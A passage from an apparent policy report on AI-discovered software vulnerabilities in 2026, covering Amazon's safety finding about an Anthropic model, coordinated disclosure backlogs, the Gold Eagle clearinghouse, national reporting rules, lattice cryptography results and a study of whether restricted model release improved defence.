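Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. The export controls followed a day later.

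The Next Web (2026) warned that if a cloud provider could trigger such action by raising concerns with the government, competition in AI had "gained a new weapon". The public evidence does not show that Amazon was trying to gain a competitive advantage. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Jassy told Bessent other companies' models worried him too, and that at least five other companies called officials. The shutdown also took a new product away from Amazon's customers and threatened its investment.

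The account of Jassy's calls comes from people familiar with Amazon, and the company declined to share details of its discussions with governments. In *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's*, Nolan (2026) could not establish whether the tests were Amazon's own idea, but cited a Politico source who said the government had asked the company for feedback.

Outsiders may doubt the motives of a company in this position even when it reports a real danger in good faith. Amazon should still be allowed to test Claude, since a distributor should check what it sells and has the staff to do it. But testers should have to declare their financial interests and send findings to the developer and CAISI at the same time. CAISI could then try to reproduce a finding before officials acted on it, unless an attack was already under way.

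After the June dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. These companies know the subject well, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell Anthropic's models and have AI businesses of their own. If officials use the scale to decide when to withdraw a model, people without a stake in the result should help write it.

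### The case for government-run computing

An agency that uses a hosted model depends on at least one company to keep it running. The company can change its terms, raise its prices, go bankrupt or fall out with the administration. An agency would be less dependent if it held the weights itself, as Grogan favours. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Alex Pascal and Ganesh Sitaraman went further, arguing that the US government should build its own AI capacity, including computing and expert staff, instead of relying on a few contractors.

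The case for government-owned computers is strongest for testing. The NSA could use them to run secret cyber tests without passing the tasks through a developer's computers. Officials could also check a report like Amazon's without using the data centre of the company that wrote it. A test laboratory needs far less computing than a company serving the public, so the government could start with one at modest cost.

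In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The government operated the machine but still needed OpenAI to provide the weights. To run the best closed models on their own computers, officials would have to negotiate with the developers. Otherwise they could train their own model or use an open-weight one, which may be months behind.

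The government would find it much harder to train a frontier model than to run one. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers up to five gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The government would also compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for engineers and buy many of the same chips.

If a government holds its own copy of a model's weights, spies have another target, and the copy does not receive the developer's new safeguards unless someone installs them. The developer would also no longer be able to see or stop misuse by officials. To run the model independently, the government would need its own logs, inspectors from outside the agency using the model, and someone with authority to switch it off.

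## Reporting and fixing the software flaws that models find

After a model finds a flaw, users remain exposed until someone fixes the code and they install the fix. Security researchers manage this period through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes the flaw after an agreed time. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*.

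AI models now find many more flaws than this procedure used to handle. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), dates the first discovery of a previously unknown flaw by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, reports of such flaws came in single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500, and Mythos Preview then found thousands.

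### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a library of encryption code. It checks certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. Mythos Preview found a flaw in those checks and built an exploit that let an attacker forge certificates, for example to run a fake bank site that looked genuine.

Anthropic calls any crash or suspected flaw that its models produce a candidate. Under its procedure for open-source software, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the candidate and, if it is real, rates its severity. Someone then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainer, who repairs the code and releases a new version. The flaw usually gets a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, such as CVE-2026-5194 for the wolfSSL flaw, so that everyone can refer to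 it the same way. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, also issues numbered advisories.

Users then have to install the new version. This can take a long time for a library such as wolfSSL, because the maker of each router or camera that contains it must first ship its own update. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and warns that this does not mean many people have installed it.

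By convention, the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes within the 90 days. For example, if Anthropic reports a flaw on 1 June and no patch appears, it can publish on 30 August. If the maintainer instead releases a patch on 15 June, Anthropic waits until about 30 July, which gives users six weeks to update. If the patch arrives on 20 August, Anthropic waits until about 4 October, five weeks past the original deadline. Anthropic's policy also allows 14-day extensions and broader exceptions, which the security company VulnCheck says make the real timetable less straightforward.

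The 90-day deadline puts pressure on a software maker that would otherwise ignore the report. It works less well for a volunteer who receives 40 reports in a week and cannot fix them all in time, because attackers also learn about any flaw that is published before it is patched.

The deadline normally runs from the date a flaw is reported, so a flaw that no human has checked yet has no deadline. In May, Anthropic described the convention as running from discovery, but it doesn't apply it that way to unchecked candidates. Thousands of the candidates that were unchecked in May were still waiting in November.

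Anthropic publishes a ledger that will let outsiders check some of its claims later. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it writes down the details in a fixed format and posts a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Nobody can practically recover the text from the hash, and changing a single letter of the text would produce a different hash. Once the waiting period ends, Anthropic publishes the text, and anyone can recompute the hash to check whether Anthropic has altered the text since posting the hash. The hash is weaker evidence of when Anthropic knew about the flaw, because the ledger's dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared.

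### What Glasswing found and how much got fixed

On 22 May Anthropic announced that it and its roughly 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gave no overall figure for how many flaws the partners had fixed.

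Such totals depend on what each organisation counts. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in the Firefox browser, but only three warranted CVE numbers, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*. The other 268 weren't necessarily harmless, because Mozilla often groups memory errors it finds internally under one number.

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. The model was therefore much better at recognising flaws than at judging their severity. If the unchecked candidates are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are truly high or critical. By then, maintainers had received about 530 reports of high or critical flaws and patched 75.

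Anthropic keeps a public dashboard covering flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, carried news of its launch in May. The table compares the dashboard's figures for that month with those in Anthropic's November update (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
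| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6 per cent of the reported flaws by May and 12 per cent by November. The true share may be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic then has to find the fix itself. The total of confirmed flaws also includes duplicates of known bugs and "won't fix" cases, which are real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to repair, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the code.

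### How the backlog grows

The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 in May (1,596 reported minus 97 patched) to 4,458 in November (5,087 minus 629). The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled over those 23 weeks, but Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers released about 23 patches, so the backlog grew by about 126 a week.

If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers patching at the same rate would have needed almost four years to finish. Some reports are mistaken or describe flaws not worth fixing, but even if a third of the unpatched ones needed no repair, the rest would take two and a half years. These rates are approximate, partly because Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from its reported totals before the November update (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

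The backlog of unreported flaws is also growing. Candidates that outside firms had not reviewed and Anthropic had not reported directly rose from 19,990 to 28,365. The gap between the number of flaws the firms had confirmed and the number reported after review grew from 1,259 to 4,147. Some of those 4,147 are duplicates that don't need reporting, but Anthropic acknowledges that it holds many confirmed bugs it has not had the capacity to report.

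Hiring more reviewers would turn candidates into reports faster, but maintainers already can't keep up with the reports. If Anthropic stopped searching until they caught up, an attacker with a similar model could still find the same flaws. It makes more sense for Anthropic to keep searching the most important software and spend more on repairs.

### Volunteers, catalogues and remedies

Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91 per cent on 22 May to 71 per cent on 2 November. Part of the drop may come from reports too recent to have been answered, though Anthropic attributes the lower figure to the volume of reports maintainers face.

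Anthropic also said in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only bugs that maintainers had patched, and they may have fixed the easiest first. Most of the serious bugs reported by then were still unpatched.

More than 60 per cent of Anthropic's reports go to maintainers without an outside firm's review. In May Anthropic labelled all of these as sent at the maintainer's request, but by November its dashboard listed such requests as only one of the reasons. A well-staffed project may prefer raw findings early, but a lone volunteer who did not ask for them has to do the checking that Anthropic skipped.

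The public catalogues were under strain before Mythos Preview existed. NIST, which adds severity scores and product details to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database, fell thousands of records behind in 2024. In April 2025 the US government renewed funding for the CVE programme only when the contract was about to expire. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub advisories, and some flaws had received both. An administrator who relies only on the catalogues can miss a fix that a maintainer released without an advisory.

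Administrators also have more patches to install. In *Patch Tuesday July 2026*, Bicer (2026) counted 570 flaws fixed in Microsoft's monthly update, 61 of them critical. In March, Bicer's *Patch Tuesday March 2026* put the monthly average over the previous 12 months at 93. Bicer's employer, Action1, sells patching software, but the counts are easy to check against Microsoft's lists. AI may not account for the whole increase. Administrators who test every patch before installing it will have to test less or fall behind.

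CISA wants organisations to fix the most dangerous flaws first. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", and its orders to civilian federal agencies give priority to flaws that attackers can demonstrably exploit. It also keeps a catalogue of flaws under attack, and The Record reported that researchers can now nominate entries. This approach suits organisations with few IT staff, such as a hospital with only two. But a low-priority flaw can become urgent within hours if attackers use AI to work out how to exploit it.

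Another remedy is to send maintainers help as well as reports. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers process bug reports. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them, and that many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches. Maintainers still have to check machine-written patches, because a bad one can break other software or leave the flaw unfixed.

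Repairs go much faster when the company that finds the flaw owns the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By the end of that period, open-source maintainers, who are mostly volunteers and worked through coordinated disclosure, had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported. This suggests that paying more people to maintain open-source code would reduce the backlog of unpatched flaws more than building a better model to find them.

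### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

If ten companies scan the same software library with similar models, its maintainer may get the same report ten times. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and help distribute patches. The Treasury had to consult the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators.

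The administration announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official said that teams of government and industry engineers would sort and fix the flaws, and that models such as Mythos would also be used to find them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Gold Eagle coordinates work but does not order companies to fix anything, and that Anthropic was expected to take part.

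Gold Eagle receives reports through VINCE, an existing CERT/CC platform where finders, software makers and coordinators discuss flaws privately. The clearinghouse does not replace existing disclosure programmes, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). CISA then launched its own successor to VINCE, called VINCE-NT, on 17 September. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT since 17 November, although CERT/CC still accepts reports through VINCE.

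Gold Eagle's achievements are hard to judge. The launch statement gave no figures for flaws received or patched. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that the government had still said very little about how Gold Eagle would work. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security, warned that "nobody will ever know if this helped" unless officials record a baseline now.

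Moussouris thought that removing duplicates and confirming flaws before they reached maintainers would be valuable. But researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever software they like, so Gold Eagle can coordinate only those who join. Moussouris also doubted that CERT/CC had the money for enough analysts. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, considered the worry about false reports somewhat outdated. He thought the government could help more by telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Unlike volunteer maintainers, officials know which industries foreign hackers are targeting.

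Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, opposed the project altogether. He argued that the private sector was doing the job well and that Congress had already given the government's role to CISA, which the administration had since cut back. It makes some sense for the Treasury to lead because big banks were early users of Mythos Preview, but software maintainers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and have little reason to know anyone at the Treasury.

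Industry has set up at least three coordination projects of its own: Akrites at the Linux Foundation, Lightwell at IBM and Red Hat, and Athena at Chainguard. Someone who finds a flaw may therefore have to decide whom to tell, and in what order, before reporting it. In July, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, CISA, the NSA and British, Dutch and Japanese agencies published joint guidance on disclosure, but guidance cannot merge these systems.

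A central store of unpatched flaws is also a target for thieves. Moussouris asked why an attacker would break into a thousand projects when one database held the "bug jackpot". The same objection applies to Anthropic, which holds thousands of confirmed flaws and shares them with outside firms. A developer can reduce the risk by storing working exploits separately from the descriptions of flaws, and by sending the clearinghouse only flaws that need national coordination, such as those that affect many software makers.

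Companies that share flaws also want protection from lawsuits, which they get partly from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if that happened. Alger (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* that the House of Representatives had approved an extension to 11 December. Wiley Rein advised in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that participants could seek protection through contracts if the law expired or did not clearly cover them. A developer should settle how it will be protected before it shares any flaws.

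### When the US government keeps a flaw

The US government sometimes keeps a flaw secret so that its agencies can use it. It decides whether to do so through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several departments weigh the flaw's value for spying or law enforcement against the danger to the software's users. In 2017 the White House defended keeping some flaws secret for use against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go undetected.

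The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a demonstrable and overriding interest in using it. A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency that has it submits a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation, according to Wiley Rein's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. The NSA runs the secretariat, as Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* explains, although it also has a strong interest in keeping flaws secret.

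The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, according to a report that the journalist Kim Zetter described in 2025. The government did not say how many it kept. Anthropic now reports about 40 flaws every two days. If a developer sent its whole backlog to the government, officials could not review each flaw as closely and would have to choose a rule for handling flaws in bulk.

Gold Eagle's launch statement did not mention the process. As written, the 2017 policy applies whenever the government learns of an unknown flaw. An earlier version, the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), expressly covered flaws that private companies had disclosed to the government. Officials could settle the matter by promising that Gold Eagle will send every confirmed flaw to its maker.

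Until they do, a developer can protect itself by telling the software's maker about a flaw no later than it tells the government. The maker can then fix the flaw whatever officials decide. An agency could still exploit the flaw until customers install the patch, so a developer that objects to this should give the government only the information needed to coordinate repairs.

Pre-release review creates another gap. The charter makes an exception for flaws obtained under non-disclosure agreements. When the charter appeared, the civil-liberties lawyer Andrew Crocker told Dark Reading, in *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, that this exception was a problem because such agreements are common. Executive Order 14409 allows nondisclosure terms when a developer lends the government a covered frontier model. Those terms are meant to protect the developer,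 but an agency might argue that they also cover flaws it finds with the model. The developer could ask for a clause requiring the agency to put such flaws through the charter's process.

### Reporting rules in China and the European Union

Since September 2021, China has required the maker of a network product to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw within two days of learning of it. The same rules generally bar people from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, and from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the maker. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how flaws reported to the industry ministry could reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations.

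Suppose Anthropic finds a flaw in a router made by a Chinese company and reports it to the company on a Monday. By Wednesday the company must tell the ministry, perhaps weeks before it has a patch. If Anthropic stays silent, the router's owners remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Anthropic should usually still report it, but could include a proposed patch and withhold the working exploit. It should take the same care with Western makers that do business in China, since they may also come under the rule.

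The rule also affects where Chinese developers can report the flaws their models find. Z.ai, which trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, could report one to an American software maker but apparently not to Gold Eagle or CERT/CC. That makes it harder for coordinators to learn that American and Chinese models have found the same flaw.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower reporting duty, set to start on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. All three go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

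This duty falls on the manufacturer and applies only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to send European authorities its backlog of flaws in other people's software, and a test exploit its model runs in a laboratory doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline. But if Anthropic sees signs of a real attack, it should tell the manufacturer at once, because waiting for the normal review would delay both the repair and the official warning. It also has to watch for attacks on flaws in its own products.

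Under China's rule, officials learn of flaws before patches exist, which a state can use to warn its own organisations or to carry out attacks. The EU's rule exposes fewer unknown flaws, but it applies only once somebody is already under attack. It is still the safer model for AI-found flaws, because a duty to report every one would give governments a large collection of flaws that they could not fix themselves.

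### Flaws in mathematics

Coordinated disclosure depends on somebody being able to issue a patch. When a flaw lies in the mathematics behind an encryption method, correct code does not help, and organisations may need years to replace the method everywhere they use it. Replacing it also does not protect encrypted messages that attackers have already recorded and can decrypt later.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers with results on lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice systems rely on the difficulty of problems such as finding two points that are unusually close together. The US government chose such systems to replace older public-key encryption, which a large quantum computer could break.

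One paper describes a new attack and three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). The proofs are machine-checked. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices, whose repeating patterns allow smaller keys. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,024, a cubic algorithm takes about 10^9 steps, a typical quasi-polynomial algorithm about 10^30 and a simple exponential one about 10^308. These figures illustrate the categories and are not estimates for Anthropic's attack.

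A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US standards for agreeing on secret keys and signing data. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), the panel said it expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to the new systems. NIST, which publishes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in both standards.

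The advice makes sense because the older systems are in greater danger from quantum computers. An organisation that stopped moving to the new standards because someone might extend the new attack would keep using a method with a known quantum attack. Organisations should, however, buy equipment whose encryption they can change again. Anthropic's publication carried some risk of helping attackers, but it also let cryptographers look for weaknesses before more organisations adopted the standards.

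Officials disclosed much less about another set of discoveries that week. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had told them of recent discoveries about current cryptography. The agencies urged a faster switch to quantum-resistant systems but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these unpublished discoveries were separate from Anthropic's lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The panel's reassurance about the lattice papers therefore does not apply to these discoveries.

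Secrecy is easier to justify for these discoveries because publishing an attack on a system in use could help criminals long before users could replace the system. But outside cryptographers can't check a secret attack or tell which systems it affects, so organisations have to trust the officials' judgement of how urgent the threat is.

Operators can start preparing without knowing the details. The NSA advised operators of national security systems to list where they use public-key cryptography and to ask suppliers how their devices verify firmware updates, according to the news summary *Cyber Security Headlines, Official Warnings and Threat Levels*. Operators will have to replace any device in which the hardware that checks an update's signature cannot be updated.

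## Measuring whether restricted release protected software

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that selected organisations could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Counting the flaws these organisations published doesn't show whether this worked, because many other companies also published more flaws in 2026. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London tried to separate the effect of access from that general rise by comparing firms that had the model with firms that could not get it.

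### How the comparison works

The group with access consists of Project Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei to small router makers, all of which Anthropic's terms exclude. The terms also exclude Russian firms, but adding them to the comparison group changed almost nothing, because nine of them published only ten flaws in total in the year studied.

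Mosk also used a comparison group of 26 large firms from other countries, including Oracle, Intel and Adobe. That comparison stops in May 2026 because some of these firms may have been among the unnamed organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June.

The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change in one group to estimate what would have happened to the other. The numbers in this example are made up.

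| | Flaws a month before launch | Flaws a month after launch | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with access | 20 | 50 | 2.5 times |
| Firm without access | 4 | 5 | 1.25 times |

If the firm with access had increased its output only as fast as the other firm, it would have published 25 flaws a month. It published 50, so the estimate is that access doubled its output. Mosk compares growth rates because the groups published such different numbers of flaws before the launch, when the average partner published 29 a month and the average Chinese firm fewer than one.

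The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate if the model had never existed. Nobody can observe that, but Mosk looked for signs that the assumption was wrong. The groups' trends did not differ significantly in the months before the partners had access, and Mosk found no effect when rerunning the analysis with a pretend launch in April 2025.

### More flaws, including serious ones

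The partners' published flaws rose by about 120 per cent relative to those of Chinese firms in the six months after launch, or about 36 more per firm each month. The table converts Mosk's estimates for several overlapping types of flaw into percentages.

| Type of flaw | Per partner each month before launch | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 120% |
| High-impact | 14 | 150% |
| Attackers can exploit it remotely without a login | 5 | 110% |
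| No automatic test can confirm it | 16 | 105% |
| Memory errors | 8 | 90% |

AI models find memory errors comparatively easily, because a crash confirms them. The partners also published twice as many flaws that can't be found without understanding what the software is supposed to do, such as missing permission checks. "High-impact" means only that the potential damage is above the median for all published flaws.

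Firms varied widely around the average. Google went from 70 flaws a month before launch to 671 between June and September, while the Linux Foundation barely changed. Giving more weight to firms with many flaws puts the increase at about 210 per cent.

The median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the partners were publishing new discoveries rather than old flaws they had held back. In-house teams also published about 32 flaws a month per firm, up from four.

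Repairs did not slow down, at least for flaws Mosk could track. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when it published it after a fix. In those records, the partners became slightly faster relative to other vendors, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributions, which pass many of these fixes on to users, still took a median of one day to do so.

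These figures leave out any flaw that a vendor has not yet fixed and published. The study implies about 470 extra published flaws a month across the 13 firms, far fewer than the 10,000 serious ones that Anthropic and its partners had reported finding by late May. A long queue of unrepaired flaws could therefore exist without affecting the measured repair times. Repairs may also since have slowed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, found that the Zero Day Initiative's median repair time had stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016 but reached 148 days in the latest quarter, which contains only 28 fixed cases.

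### Outside researchers moved to other code

Many large vendors pay bug bounties to outside researchers who find flaws in their software. After the launch, outside researchers who searched the partners' code were competing with in-house teams that had a better model. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Compared with researchers who had never worked on the partners' code, those who had worked only on it reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in that code after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were no more likely to stop work.

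This could spread some of the benefit of restricted release to companies without the model. But the percentages are based on small numbers. For researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on the partners' code, the drop amounts to about one flaw every two years. Part of the drop may also continue a trend that began in 2025.

Over the same period, outsiders' reports of flaws in the partners' code roughly tripled. Most of the increase came from people who had received no credit in 2024. Lbath and colleagues found the same influx of newcomers across all software, where first-time finders received 70 per cent of credits in 2026, up from 51 per cent in 2025. Public AI models may have helped many of them.

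The newcomers make Mosk's main result harder to interpret. In-house teams account for only about a third of the rise in the partners' published flaws. Outsiders account for about two-fifths, and the finders of the rest are unknown. Some of the outsiders may have worked for Anthropic or another partner, but access to Mythos Preview cannot directly explain reports from people without it. Well-known American products may simply have attracted more new researchers than Chinese routers did.

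### What attackers did

Mosk found no sign that doubling the number of published flaws led to more attacks, even though publishing a flaw tells attackers about it. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the flaws in the partners' software within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall even when the number they exploit stays the same. Suppose the partners publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4 per cent. Access to the model then raises the total by 120 per cent, to 2,200, and attackers use none of the 1,200 extra flaws. The share falls by almost 0.8 points, to 0.64 per cent, but customers still face 14 exploited flaws.

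As far as the data can show, the partners together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The number did not change significantly relative to the large non-Chinese firms. But this comparison covers only two months after the launch, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of about two-fifths.

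Mosk's abstract concludes that frontier AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them", but the body of the paper is more cautious. If the partners had found flaws that attackers were about to use, the number of zero-day attacks on their products should eventually fall, and so far it has not. However, most of the zero-days used by September were probably developed before the launch, and the partners' products suffer only about four a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect. The evidence shows that attackers were not using the extra flaws, but not that they would have used them if the partners had left them unfixed.

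Attackers had more material to work with. The number of flaws in the partners' software with publicly available exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly matching the rise in disclosed flaws. Researchers publish much of this code to demonstrate the flaws, and criminals can copy it.

### How well the results hold up

Anthropic chose partners that were among the largest American vendors, which might have increased their searches for flaws in 2026 anyway. The 26 large non-Chinese firms are a fairer comparison in this respect, and relative to them the partners' increase was only about 40 per cent. Part of the difference arises because that comparison ends in May and the effect took time to build. Even relative to Chinese firms, the increase measured from February was about 27 per cent in the first month of access and 68 per cent in the second.

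The summer figures show why Mosk had to stop there. Oracle, one of the 26, went from 28 flaws a month before the launch to more than 700 between June and September. It may have joined Glasswing in June or used another company's model, but the published records don't show which.

Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's ordinary models, including Opus 4.6. When Mosk allowed for a separate change starting with Opus 4.6's release in February, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell from 120 per cent to about 60 per cent. The lower estimate may be too low, because launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and the adjustment counts that month's rise as part of the earlier period. Still, a government should treat "more than doubled" as the effect of Mythos Preview plus some of the advantage of having Anthropic's other models.

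With only 13 treated firms, one unusual company could distort the average. When any one firm is left out, the estimated increase stays between about 100 and 140 per cent. Statistical tests designed for small groups also make chance an unlikely explanation, although the plausible range for the increase runs from about 40 to 240 per cent. The evidence that the partners published more flaws is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of increase. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established".

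The comparison would be biased if Chinese officials had tightened disclosure rules around the time of the launch. But the number of flaws published in Chinese firms' software rose from 157 to 193 a month, and independent bodies, which don't need the vendor's cooperation, still published just over 60 per cent of them. Mosk cannot rule out that officials kept some flaws out of public databases altogether.

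The Chinese group is less reliable for comparing attacks than for comparing disclosures. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for more than two-fifths of its flaws. Evidence of exploitation typically appears about 175 days after a flaw's publication for Chinese products, but on the day of publication for the partners' products. Only eight Chinese flaws in the sample count as exploited within three months, so a few more or fewer could noticeably change the result.

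Vendors can also choose not to publish a flaw, fixing one that their own staff found without giving it a catalogue number. If some partners began publishing repairs they would once have made quietly, the count would rise without any improvement in security. The shorter publication times are evidence against a release of old flaws, but they don't show whether partners changed what they chose to publish.

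Finally, the study follows flaws only until the vendor issues a patch, which many customers are slow to install. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of known exploited flaws in 2025. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that most exploitation in company break-ins doesn't necessarily involve new zero-days, and that known flaws and late patching remain central. A vendor could therefore fix hundreds of obscure flaws without addressing its customers' main weakness.

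### Epoch AI's count and a rival explanation

Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 large vendors and open-source organisations. In *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), it reported about 1,500 for June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI's later update (2026) put the counts at about 1,550 for June and 2,500 for July. It also raised the pre-announcement high from 440 to 490, because organisations revise their records after publication.

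The rise continued into the autumn and went far beyond the Glasswing partners. The monthly totals for all organisations in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to about 106,000 flaws from January to November 2026, compared with 42,000 in the same months of 2025. These counts have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the increase came from restricted access.

Epoch AI suggested that money might explain part of the spike. The partners had credits from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as much. In curl, a program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Mosk's study cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money, because the partners received both. If the money explains much of the spike, a government could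 get some of the same benefit by paying for searches with models already on sale.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) is much more sceptical. It attributed only 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. This doesn't contradict Mosk, who counts the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco publish. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*, Anthropic's public ledger covers only its reports to open-source projects and leaves out what those partners find in their own software.

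### Signs that attackers are speeding up

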